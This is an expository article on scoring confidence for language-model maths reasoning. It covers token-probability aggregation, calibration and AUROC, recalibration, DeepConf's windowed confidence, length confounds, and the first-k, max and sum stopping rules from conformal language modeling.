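# Confidence scores from sampled reasoning chains: first-k, max and sum compared on maths problems

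## What the scores measure and how they are judged

A confidence score for a language model is meant to rise with the chance that the model's output is right. One way to get such a score is to have the model attempt the same problem several times and compute the score from all the attempts. Work on conformal language modeling, a method for returning a set of outputs that contains an acceptable one with a chosen probability, offers three rules for doing this. First-k counts the attempts, max takes the highest likelihood the model assigned to any attempt, and sum adds the likelihoods. A score that works well for users who want a set of attempts containing a right answer can work poorly for users who want a single answer they can rely on.

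### Tokens, temperature and repeated sampling

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and the text so far. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it, and the model computes the next set of probabilities. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, write the probability of a whole output y₁ … yₙ for a problem x as a product of these steps:

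P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The product shrinks quickly. Two hundred tokens at a probability of 0.95 each give about 0.00004, although no single step was doubtful.

Temperature sets how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. A temperature T raises every token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. Near zero, sampling almost always picks the most likely token, so repeated attempts come out almost identical. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, gives a range of 0 to 2. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) followed the model makers' advice and sampled one open model at 1.0 and two others at 0.6.

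At temperatures above zero, the same problem yields different texts because each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next. If one attempt opens with "Each pack" and another with "First, find the total", the probabilities of all later tokens differ slightly, and the two attempts may use different methods and reach different answers. A chain is one such generation, including both the written reasoning and the final answer.

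### A chain, a set of chains, an answer

Suppose pens come in packs of 6, and Mira buys 4 packs and gives away 9 pens. How many does she have left? Four sampled chains might look as follows. The scores are invented, and each stands for the chain's length-normalised likelihood, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

| Chain | Reasoning | Final answer | Chain score |
|---|---|---|---|
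| A | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 9 = 15 | 15 | 0.93 |
| B | Counts up in sixes to 24, then takes off 9 | 15 | 0.81 |
| C | 4 + 6 = 10; 10 − 9 = 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| D | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 9 = 16 | 16 | 0.72 |

A chain score applies to one row of the table. A set score applies to a group of rows and should rise with the chance that at least one of them is right. An answer score applies to one final answer and is calculated from every chain that reaches it, so the score for 15 depends on chains A and B.

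If sampling had stopped after C and A, the set would have contained a right answer, and a high set score would have been justified. But someone who needed a single answer would still have had to choose between 1 and 15. More sampling also affects the two tasks differently. An extra chain can never remove a right answer from the set, but it can change which answer leads. If ten chains give ten different answers and one is right, the set is successful even though no single answer deserves much trust.

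### Likely text and correct answers

In the table, chain C scores higher than chain B, although C is wrong and B is right. Likelihood measures how predictable the text is, including its wording. B counts up in sixes, which is an unusual way to put the solution, and each unexpected word lowers its score. C is fluent and conventional. Its mistake comes early, at the plus sign, and once the chain contains "10 − 9 =", the token "1" is nearly certain and is correct as arithmetic.

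Ma and colleagues measured this effect in five open models on school-level word problems. One of their scores used only the tokens of the final answer. For Qwen3-8B-Thinking, the average gap between that score and actual accuracy was 0.042 on GSM8K, a set of such problems, where the model got 95.8% right. On GSMHard, a variant with larger numbers, the gap was 0.190 and the model got 81.0% right. Both gaps equal the share of wrong answers, as they would if the score were always 1. Llama-3.1-8B got only 35.0% of GSMHard right, and the gap was 0.622, so its average confidence must have been close to 0.97 if the score was too high throughout.

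The probabilities still carry some information about whether a chain is right. Ma and colleagues also plotted a moving average of Llama-3.1-8B's token probabilities along its GSM8K chains. The curves for right and wrong chains overlapped at first, since many chains open with the same phrases, and then separated. The useful signal was a small difference spread over the whole derivation.

The usual maths tests check only the final answer, so they also count a chain as right when incorrect reasoning leads to a correct answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a finding by Nguyen and colleagues that this happens often. A score fitted to labels from these tests therefore estimates the chance that the answer matches, which is a weaker standard than a valid derivation.

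### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if, among answers scored at 0.8, about 80% are right. To test this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Say one bin has 60 answers with a mean confidence of 0.95, of which 48 (80%) are right, and another has 40 answers with a mean confidence of 0.60, of which 22 (55%) are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Some papers also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.15.

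Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Del and colleagues define as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

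Good ranking and good calibration do not imply each other. Suppose three right answers score 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and two wrong ones score 0.96 and 0.95. The ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but the mean confidence is 0.97 and only 60% of the answers are right, so the calibration error is 0.37 if all five fall in one bin. A score that gave all five answers 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated on this set but would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

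Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Given some problems with known answers, one can fit a rising curve that maps raw scores to observed accuracy. Isotonic regression fits such a curve without assuming a particular shape. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it cut the calibration error of an answer-token score from 0.304 to 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1-8B on GSM8K. A rising curve can't move a right answer above a wrong one that scored higher, so a score with no ranking ability gains little from the repair. A threshold has the same limit, because it splits the ranking at one point without changing the order.

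### Coverage and what it costs

Sets need further measures. Coverage is the share of problems for which the returned set contains a right answer. A system can raise it simply by returning more chains, so the figure means little without the size of the sets and the number of samples drawn to build them. Those last two differ when a rejection rule drops a chain for being too unlikely or too close to one already kept. The system may also abstain, returning no answer or no usable set because it can't reach the required reliability. Take five problems and a sampling budget of eight chains for each:

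| Problem | Chains drawn | Chains returned | Right answer in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | no |
| 5 | 8 | abstains | – |

The system abstained on one of the five problems, a rate of 20%. It drew 20 chains, an average of 4 per problem, and returned four sets averaging 2 chains each. Coverage is 60% over all five problems but 75% over the four with a set, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which denominator each one uses. Set size is also ambiguous, because three chains that all end in 15 can be counted as three texts or one answer.

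First-k, max and sum can be compared fairly by fixing one quantity, usually the coverage target, and finding which rule reaches it with the fewest samples or smallest sets. ECE and AUROC also apply to sets, where the outcome to predict is whether the set contains a right answer.

### GSM8K and MATH

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of problems released in 2021. GSM8K, by Cobbe and colleagues, contains grade-school word problems with numerical answers, including 1,319 in its test set. MATH, by Hendrycks and colleagues, contains harder problems from school mathematics competitions. For both, a program extracts the final answer from a chain and compares it with a reference answer. Ma and colleagues extracted answers by searching after a fixed marker and acknowledged that badly formatted output may itself cause errors. Answers in MATH can also be fractions or algebraic expressions,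 so the checker needs a rule for deciding that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same.

Both tests are now too easy for frontier models. According to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), it took about three years for a model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to pass 90% on GSM8K, and OpenAI's o1 was almost perfect on MATH in December 2024. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a saturated legacy benchmark. Progress since then is visible on harder problems, such as those in the current suite of MathArena, an evaluation platform for mathematics. The best model of May 2025, o4-mini, has an estimated score of 17.6% on that suite, compared with 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, the leader in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026).

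A comparison of the three rules on GSM8K is most informative when the model often fails. The five small open models that Ma and colleagues tested got between 65.0% and 95.8% of the problems right. At 95.8%, a single chain already meets a 95% coverage target, so a stopping rule is unnecessary. Only about 55 of the 1,319 answers would be wrong, and the AUROC would depend on how the score ranks those 55 against the rest. Estimates are also noisier when there are fewer problems. When Del and colleagues scored answers by the model's own stated confidence, the AUROC varied under resampling by 1.3 points out of 100 on GSM8K and by 7.6 on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest.

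### Access to token probabilities

Max and sum need the probability of every token in the chain. First-k needs only a count, so it works with ordinary text output unless it is paired with a rejection rule that uses likelihoods. Anyone can get the probabilities by running an open-weight model on their own machine. Commercial interfaces now rarely provide them, at least for the strongest models.

OpenAI's interface has a setting, logprobs, that returns the logarithm of the probability of each token in the visible reply. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requests must omit both logprobs and temperature when reasoning mode is on. Developers can turn this mode off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Token probabilities from these models are therefore available only for chains written with reasoning mode off.

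*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as returning token probabilities and Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro as not returning them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and was told that the 3.x models were working as intended.

Anthropic has never offered the probabilities for its Claude models. Claude 4.7 and later models also accept only a temperature of 1, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Repeated calls at that setting still produce varied chains, so first-k remains usable.

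*LLM-FACETS* (2026) lists DeepSeek and xAI among other providers that return token probabilities, and *LLMbench* (2026) adds selected open models hosted by Fireworks and Together. Open models are less capable, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of them on MathArena, trails GPT-6.1 Sol by 26 percentage points, which *Beyond Benchmarks* puts at four to six months behind the frontier.

Researchers who study closed models mostly use signals in the text itself, such as the confidence a model states in words or the share of chains that agree. Hsiao found that stated confidence was the steadier signal on recent GPT models, but the study tested how they judged summaries and other writing and did not include mathematics. The evidence for mathematics comes from three open reasoning models. Del and colleagues averaged stated confidence with agreement over eight chains and reached an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K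 without using token probabilities.

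## Scoring one chain from its token probabilities

Scoring a chain from its token probabilities requires choosing which tokens to use and how to combine their probabilities. The tokens can be the whole chain, the final answer alone or a window of consecutive tokens. The score is usually the product, geometric mean, arithmetic mean or minimum of their probabilities.

### Four formulas on one chain

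Let p₁ … pₙ be the probabilities that the model gave to the n tokens it wrote.

- Product: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- Geometric mean: (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)
- Arithmetic mean: (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n
- Minimum: the smallest of p₁ … pₙ

Chain C from the pens problem reads "4 + 6 = 10; 10 − 9 = 1". It is wrong because it adds 4 and 6 instead of multiplying them. Suppose the model gave its eleven tokens these probabilities:

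| 4 | + | 6 | = | 10 | ; | 10 | − | 9 | = | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The geometric mean of all eleven is the 0.90 that the chain scored earlier. Other choices give very different numbers for the same text:

| Tokens used | Product | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
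| Whole chain | 0.303 | 0.897 | 0.921 | 0.40 |
| Weakest four in a row | 0.349 | 0.769 | 0.818 | 0.40 |
| Last four | 0.941 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.97 |
| Final answer | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The chain goes wrong at the plus sign, which is also its only low-confidence token. The minimum is the plus sign's probability. In the averages over the whole chain, ten confident tokens largely offset that low value, and the last two rows leave it out. The geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean, and it falls further below when the probabilities are uneven, so a single low-probability token lowers the geometric mean more.

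### The effect of length

The raw product penalises a chain for every token in it. A 60-token chain with a probability of 0.98 at each step has a product of 0.30, while a 20-token chain with 0.95 at each step has a product of 0.36, even though the model was surer throughout the longer chain. The geometric means, 0.98 and 0.95, rank the two chains correctly. The product for a long chain can also be too small for 32-bit arithmetic to store. At 0.9 per token, it is about 10⁻¹³⁷ for 3,000 tokens. Programs therefore add logarithms and compute the geometric mean as exp((log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

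This length normalisation removes the penalty, but the score still depends on length. Suppose chain C went on to restate its result in eleven more tokens at 0.99 each. The answer is no more likely to be right, yet the geometric mean rises from 0.90 to 0.94, while the product falls from 0.30 to 0.27. *U-Space* (2026) reports a similar test on real models, in which lengthening the reasoning without adding information affected summed and averaged log-likelihoods differently. It also reports that wrong chains were typically longer than right ones, with medians 1.33 to 4.79 times as long across four benchmarks, although the two distributions overlapped considerably. A score that penalises length can therefore pick out wrong chains without measuring the model's certainty.

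The choice between raw and normalised probabilities matters little for answers of a few words. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026), the two gave AUROCs within 0.01 of each other on five sets of short-answer questions about images. The paper recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers.

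Averaging over a long chain also dilutes the effect of important tokens on the score. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports that about 20% of positions substantially influence the direction of the reasoning, and that at the others the top candidate often has a probability above 0.9. When the researchers used likelihood as a training reward, they averaged over only the least certain 20% of positions.

### Whole chain or final answer

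Ma and colleagues compared whole-chain and answer-only scores on five open models. They used 1,319 problems from GSM8K, 400 from GSMHard and 300 from SVAMP, a collection of short arithmetic word problems. In their tables they label the geometric mean "joint", although it is not the raw product. The figures below are expected calibration errors before any correction. The last column is for a self-verification score, obtained by asking the model whether its answer is true.

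| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Whole chain, arithmetic | Whole chain, geometric | Final answer, geometric | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.165 | 0.097 |
| | GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.615 | 0.333 |
| | SVAMP | 82.7% | 0.057 | 0.170 | 0.171 | 0.099 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 77.5% | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0.218 | 0.055 |
| | GSMHard | 25.8% | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.722 | 0.251 |
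| | SVAMP | 82.0% | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.104 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSM8K | 65.0% | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.302 | 0.315 |
| | GSMHard | 32.0% | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.631 | 0.634 |
| | SVAMP | 72.8% | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| | GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.183 |
| | SVAMP | 97.2% | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
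| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSM8K | 93.8% | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| | GSMHard | 70.1% | 0.266 | 0.256 | 0.298 | 0.285 |
| | SVAMP | 94.3% | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.058 |

With arithmetic means, scoring the whole chain gave a lower error than scoring the final answer in all 15 cases, though some confidence intervals overlap. With geometric means, it gave a lower error in every case except Qwen3-8B-Thinking on SVAMP. For the answer tokens, the two means never differed by more than 0.007.

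Ma and colleagues attribute the advantage of scoring the whole chain to the way right and wrong chains gradually separate along the derivation. A score computed from the answer alone discards this information.

The comparison between the two whole-chain means is less clear. The geometric mean had the lower error in 11 of the 15 cases, including all five on GSMHard. But for Llama-3.1-8B it was much better on GSMHard and much worse on SVAMP. If its errors ran in one direction on each dataset, its average score was about 0.67 on GSMHard, where the model's accuracy was 35%, and 0.66 on SVAMP, where accuracy was 83%. The score would then have been far too high on the hard problems and too low on the easy ones. A small raw calibration error may mean only that the score happens to be close to the model's accuracy on that dataset.

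Answer tokens score so high because the reasoning before them has already settled the answer, rightly or wrongly, as with the final "1" in chain C. According to *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, answer-token probabilities after reasoning reflect commitment to the chain. These probabilities rose with the number of times the answer had already appeared in the chain.

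A higher answer log-probability can even predict a wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open models, including Qwen3-8B, which can run with its reasoning mode on or off using the same weights. Higher values predicted right answers when the mode was off but wrong answers when it was on.

### Scores that need extra computation

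The self-verification score comes from a follow-up question. After the model has answered, it reads a prompt asking whether the answer is true, and the score is

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

This beat the whole-chain geometric mean in only 5 of the 15 cases Ma and colleagues tested. The standard version also runs the problem and the whole response through the model a second time. Ma and colleagues tried appending the question to the original generation instead, which cut the tokens processed by 88% on average. The error stayed the same or fell in 10 of 15 cases. Most of the exceptions were Llama models, and the worst was Llama-3.2-3B on GSMHard, where the error rose from 0.251 to 0.481.

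Their other method keeps the chain fixed and runs the model several times with random parts of the network switched off (dropout). If the answer-token probabilities vary a lot between runs, the confidence score falls. This method had the lowest raw error on GSMHard for every model, at 0.028 for Qwen3-8B-Thinking and between 0.078 and 0.188 for the others. But it needs about five extra passes, and Ma and colleagues chose the dropout rate for each model and dataset using 100 labelled problems, whereas the scores in the table were not tuned this way.

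### Recalibration on labelled problems

Ma and colleagues corrected the scores in two ways. One was isotonic regression. The other, Platt scaling, fits a curve with a fixed S shape:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

Here s is the raw score on a log-odds scale, and a and b are the fitted numbers. They used this form for self-verification. For answer tokens they used temperature scaling, a related method with one parameter, which divides the model's internal token scores by a fitted number before converting them to probabilities. The fitted values ran from 1.67 to 4.48. Values above 1 make the probabilities less extreme, so the scaling lowered every model's confidence.

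The next table shows both corrections applied to the arithmetic mean of the answer tokens. The labelled problems and the test problems come from the same model and dataset only in the first four rows.

| Correction fitted on | Applied to | Raw error | Isotonic | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | same | 0.166 | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | same | 0.622 | 0.064 | 0.091 |
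| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | same | 0.062 | 0.019 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | same | 0.298 | 0.077 | 0.131 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 |
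| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 |

A curve fitted on easy problems helps somewhat on hard ones, because it at least lowers scores that are too high. A curve fitted on hard problems usually makes the scores on easy ones worse. On GSMHard, a score near 1 means only a modest chance of being right, so a curve fitted there lowers GSM8K scores too much. Results are just as uneven when a curve fitted on one model is applied to another. Qwen's GSMHard curve worked well for Llama on the same problems, but its GSM8K curve nearly quadrupled Llama's error.

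As few as 50 labelled problems brought most of the improvement in many settings. GSMHard needed fewer than GSM8K or SVAMP. When a model is usually right, a small random sample contains few of the wrong answers that reveal overconfidence, so Ma and colleagues suggest oversampling the model's mistakes when labels are scarce. Recalibration can make a good score slightly worse. For Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, isotonic regression raised the error of the whole-chain geometric mean from 0.025 to 0.035.

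After isotonic regression, the whole chain lost most of its lead. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the geometric means had calibration errors of 0.056 for the whole chain and 0.054 for the final answer. Calibration error alone cannot show which of two corrected scores is more useful, because a constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-4B's corrected answer score had a Brier score of 0.059 on GSM8K and 0.217 on GSMHard, slightly worse than the 0.058 and 0.210 from giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's whole-chain arithmetic mean did beat a constant on GSM8K, scoring 0.131 against 0.145 without any correction.

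### DeepConf and the weakest window

An average over thousands of tokens can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, proposed a method called DeepConf that looks for such stretches. It starts from a different quantity at each position, the token confidence:

C = −(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₖ) / k

P₁ to Pₖ are the probabilities of the k most likely candidate tokens, regardless of which one the model then wrote. With k = 3, candidates at 0.98, 0.01 and 0.005 give a confidence of 3.31, and candidates at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20 give 1.19. A sharply peaked distribution scores higher because the other candidates have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms raise the score. The score can be well above 1, so it is not a probability.

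DeepConf averages token confidence over a sliding window, such as 2,048 tokens. It scores the chain by the lowest window average, the mean of the lowest 10% of window averages, or the mean confidence over the last 2,048 tokens. Fu and colleagues observed that confidence drops sharply around words such as "wait" and "however", and that reasoning often deteriorates towards the end of a long chain.

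They tested each score by how much it improved a vote among 512 chains. Weighting votes by mean confidence over the whole chain had almost no effect on accuracy. Keeping only the 10% of chains with the most confident endings had larger effects, raising accuracy in some cases and lowering it in others. On AIME 2025 it raised GPT-OSS-120B from 97.0% to 99.9%. On problems from HMMT 2025, another American contest, it raised DeepSeek-8B from 69.6% to 83.9% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%. Qwen3-32B's accuracy barely changed on either contest. The HMMT set has 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to about four problems.

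DeepConf can also stop a chain partway, when a window's confidence falls below a threshold set from 16 complete chains. This reduced generated tokens by up to 84.7%. The gains may depend on having very many chains. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that, with 128 chains per problem, scores of this kind changed the majority vote only marginally, except where the strictest filtering left few chains in the vote.

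### Does confidence just measure length?

If wrong chains tend to be longer, a score that falls with length will look informative. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested DeepConf's lowest-window score for this effect. Mallappa used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to sample 16 chains for each of 200 problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and 300 from GSM8K. The AUROC compared right and wrong chains for the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems did not affect it. Only 31 of the MATH-500 problems and 96 of the GSM8K problems had both kinds of chain.

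| Ranking by | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest 2,048-token window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window, with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

To remove the effect of chain length, Mallappa fitted a line predicting the score from the logarithm of length, then ranked chains by their residuals. The ranking was indistinguishable from guessing on both MATH-500 (95% interval 0.372 to 0.607) and GSM8K (0.463 to 0.575). The same was true of mean confidence over the whole chain.

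This alone does not prove that length lowers the score, since a struggling model might both write more and be less sure. Mallappa therefore also compared scores within single chains. As the portion scored grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest window average on MATH-500 fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the same confidence values into random order, the drop was only 0.15. Confidence drifts slowly in real chains, so even a 2,048-token window does not smooth out the drift, and a longer chain has more chances to reach a low point.

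The 2,048-token window was also too long for many of these chains. Among those that reached an answer, 44% on MATH-500 and 75% on GSM8K were shorter than the window, so their lowest window score was just the mean over the whole chain. A moving average with a memory of about 256 tokens reached 0.684 on MATH-500, still below the result for chain length, and shorter windows did not improve the result on GSM8K.

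Mallappa limits the conclusion to this small model and these two benchmarks. Fu and colleagues used models of 8 to 120 billion parameters on harder problems, where the link between length and correctness may differ. But length can also predict correctness well in larger models. In Althoubi's tests on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, length alone reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark. No one has yet repeated the length-removed test at the scale where DeepConf reported its gains.

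### What else the probabilities track

A second challenge is that token probabilities may not help calibration. An earlier method, UQAC, follows the model's attention weights back from the answer to find the tokens the answer depends on, and multiplies their probabilities. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept UQAC's choice of tokens but replaced every probability with the same constant. This generally improved calibration across the Qwen2.5 models they tried, even though the score then depends only on how many tokens UQAC selects. With a constant of 0.9, five tokens give 0.59 and ten give 0.35.

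This undermines the probabilities as calibrated confidence scores, but much less as a way to rank chains. Li and colleagues computed calibration error on samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On such a sample, a score that is always 0.9 has an error of 0.4 however accurate the model is, and almost any change that lowers the score will reduce the error. The balanced samples also mean that their errors can't be compared with those of Ma and colleagues. The geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole chain ranked chains better than UQAC did, with an average AUROC of 0.738 against 0.616 over eight models and four maths benchmarks. Li and colleagues also proposed a score that counts the tokens where two models strongly disagree about what comes next. It had an AUROC of 0.753, or 0.808 when combined with the chain's mean token probability.

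These AUROCs compare chains from different problems, which can make a score look better than it is. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two problems and ten chains for each. The model gets nine right on the first problem and one right on the second. If every chain for the first scores 1 and every chain for the second scores 0, the AUROC over all twenty is 0.9. Within either problem it is 0.5, so the score doesn't help choose between chains for the same problem.

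Zhou and colleagues measured the two abilities separately for five models on AIME problems and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used the AUROC within a problem for one ability. For the other, they took pairs of problems that a model solves at different rates and measured the chance that the problem it solves more often has the higher average score.

| Score, averaged over the whole chain | Right against wrong within a problem | Easier against harder problems |
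|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the top candidate | 0.528 | 0.659 |
| DeepConf's token confidence | 0.615 | 0.733 |

The first row is the closest to a geometric mean of token probabilities, and within a problem it was barely better than guessing. Part of the gap between the columns comes from problems that the model always or never solves, which count only in the second column. Without them, the gap shrank, and for token confidence it was no longer statistically clear. The practical difference is still large. A whole-chain score gives some indication of whether the model can solve a problem, which helps in judging a set of chains, but a much weaker indication of which chain to believe.

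Digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher certainty than ordinary words in all five models, and the later pieces of a long word had higher certainty than the first. A chain written mostly in equations can therefore outscore one written in prose for reasons unrelated to correctness. Removing the later word pieces from the average did not consistently help.

Position had a clearer effect. The opening of a chain was enough to rank problems by difficulty but barely helped to tell right chains from wrong ones. The last few hundred tokens were better at telling them apart. Answer tokens alone gave the highest average AUROC within problems, 0.633. This seems to conflict with Althoubi's reversed signal, but Zhou and colleagues used the gap between the first and twentieth candidates, while Althoubi used the log-probability of the answer. An answer-only score needs checking on the model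 at hand before use.

### Choosing a default

Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, compared three ways of combining probabilities on 200 questions each from GSM8K and two non-mathematical tests. For the two conventional language models in the study, the average calibration errors were:

| Model | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
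| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.187 | 0.211 | 0.567 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.189 | 0.203 | 0.322 |

They call the minimum degenerate, because it reduces a whole response to its least certain token and makes these models look far too unsure. Part of this again comes from the overall level of the scores. The minimum had the lowest error of the three for LLaDA-8B, an extremely overconfident diffusion model that fills in its text in several passes. But the minimum also falls as a chain gets longer, since every extra token is another chance of a low value, so it brings back the length dependence that normalisation was meant to reduce.

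The best default is the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole chain. It needs only probabilities the model has already computed, and it stays between 0 and 1 at any length. In Li and colleagues' results, it had a higher AUROC than the arithmetic mean in 31 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, though the difference in averages was small (0.738 and 0.727). The probabilities of the answer tokens alone are a poor substitute because they are often close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

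The raw score is not a probability of being right, but a practitioner can convert it to one by fitting an isotonic curve on labelled problems that match the intended use in model, sampling temperature and difficulty. Fifty problems may be enough if the model fails often, but a model that rarely fails needs more. The practitioner can also use these problems to check whether the score ranks chains better than length does. If the chains run to thousands of tokens, a score from the last or lowest-confidence window is also worth testing on the same problems, since that is where DeepConf's gains appeared.

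## Scoring a set of chains by size, best member or total

A set score turns all the chains drawn so far for one problem into a single number. The system keeps sampling until that number reaches a threshold or the sampling budget runs out. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, compared three such scores. For k chains with chain scores s₁ … sₖ, they are:

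- First-k: k
- Max: the largest of s₁ … sₖ
- Sum: s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

First-k, the paper's baseline, comes from a coin-toss model in which every sample has the same chance of being right. Max is based on the idea that a set is only as good as its best element. The paper offers sum as an alternative without a separate argument, although sum can naturally be read as an expected number of right chains.

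### Two problems and three stopping points

Suppose a model can draw up to five chains for each of two problems, one easy for it and one hard. The thresholds are 3 samples for first-k, 0.92 for max and 2.6 for sum. These numbers are invented; a real system would fit its thresholds to labelled problems.

| Chain | Easy: score | Easy: max | Easy: sum | Hard: score | Hard: max | Hard: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
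| 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 2.61 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.54 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 4.42 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 3.63 |

First-k stops after three chains on both problems. Sum stops after three on the easy problem and four on the hard one. Max stops after four on the easy problem but never reaches its threshold on the hard one, so the procedure of Quach and colleagues returns the chains it has when the budget runs out. When max does stop, it returns the whole set, so the user gets all four chains for the easy problem, not just the one that scored 0.93.

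These differences follow from the definitions by arithmetic. They are not experimental findings, and they don't show which rule works best on real problems.

### What first-k counts

The k in first-k is a number of whole chains, not the first k tokens of a chain or the k candidate tokens in DeepConf's formula. With a threshold of 3, the system keeps the first three chains it draws, whatever they contain. It can draw all three at once because the number is fixed in advance. With max and sum, whether the system draws another chain depends on the scores of the chains so far.

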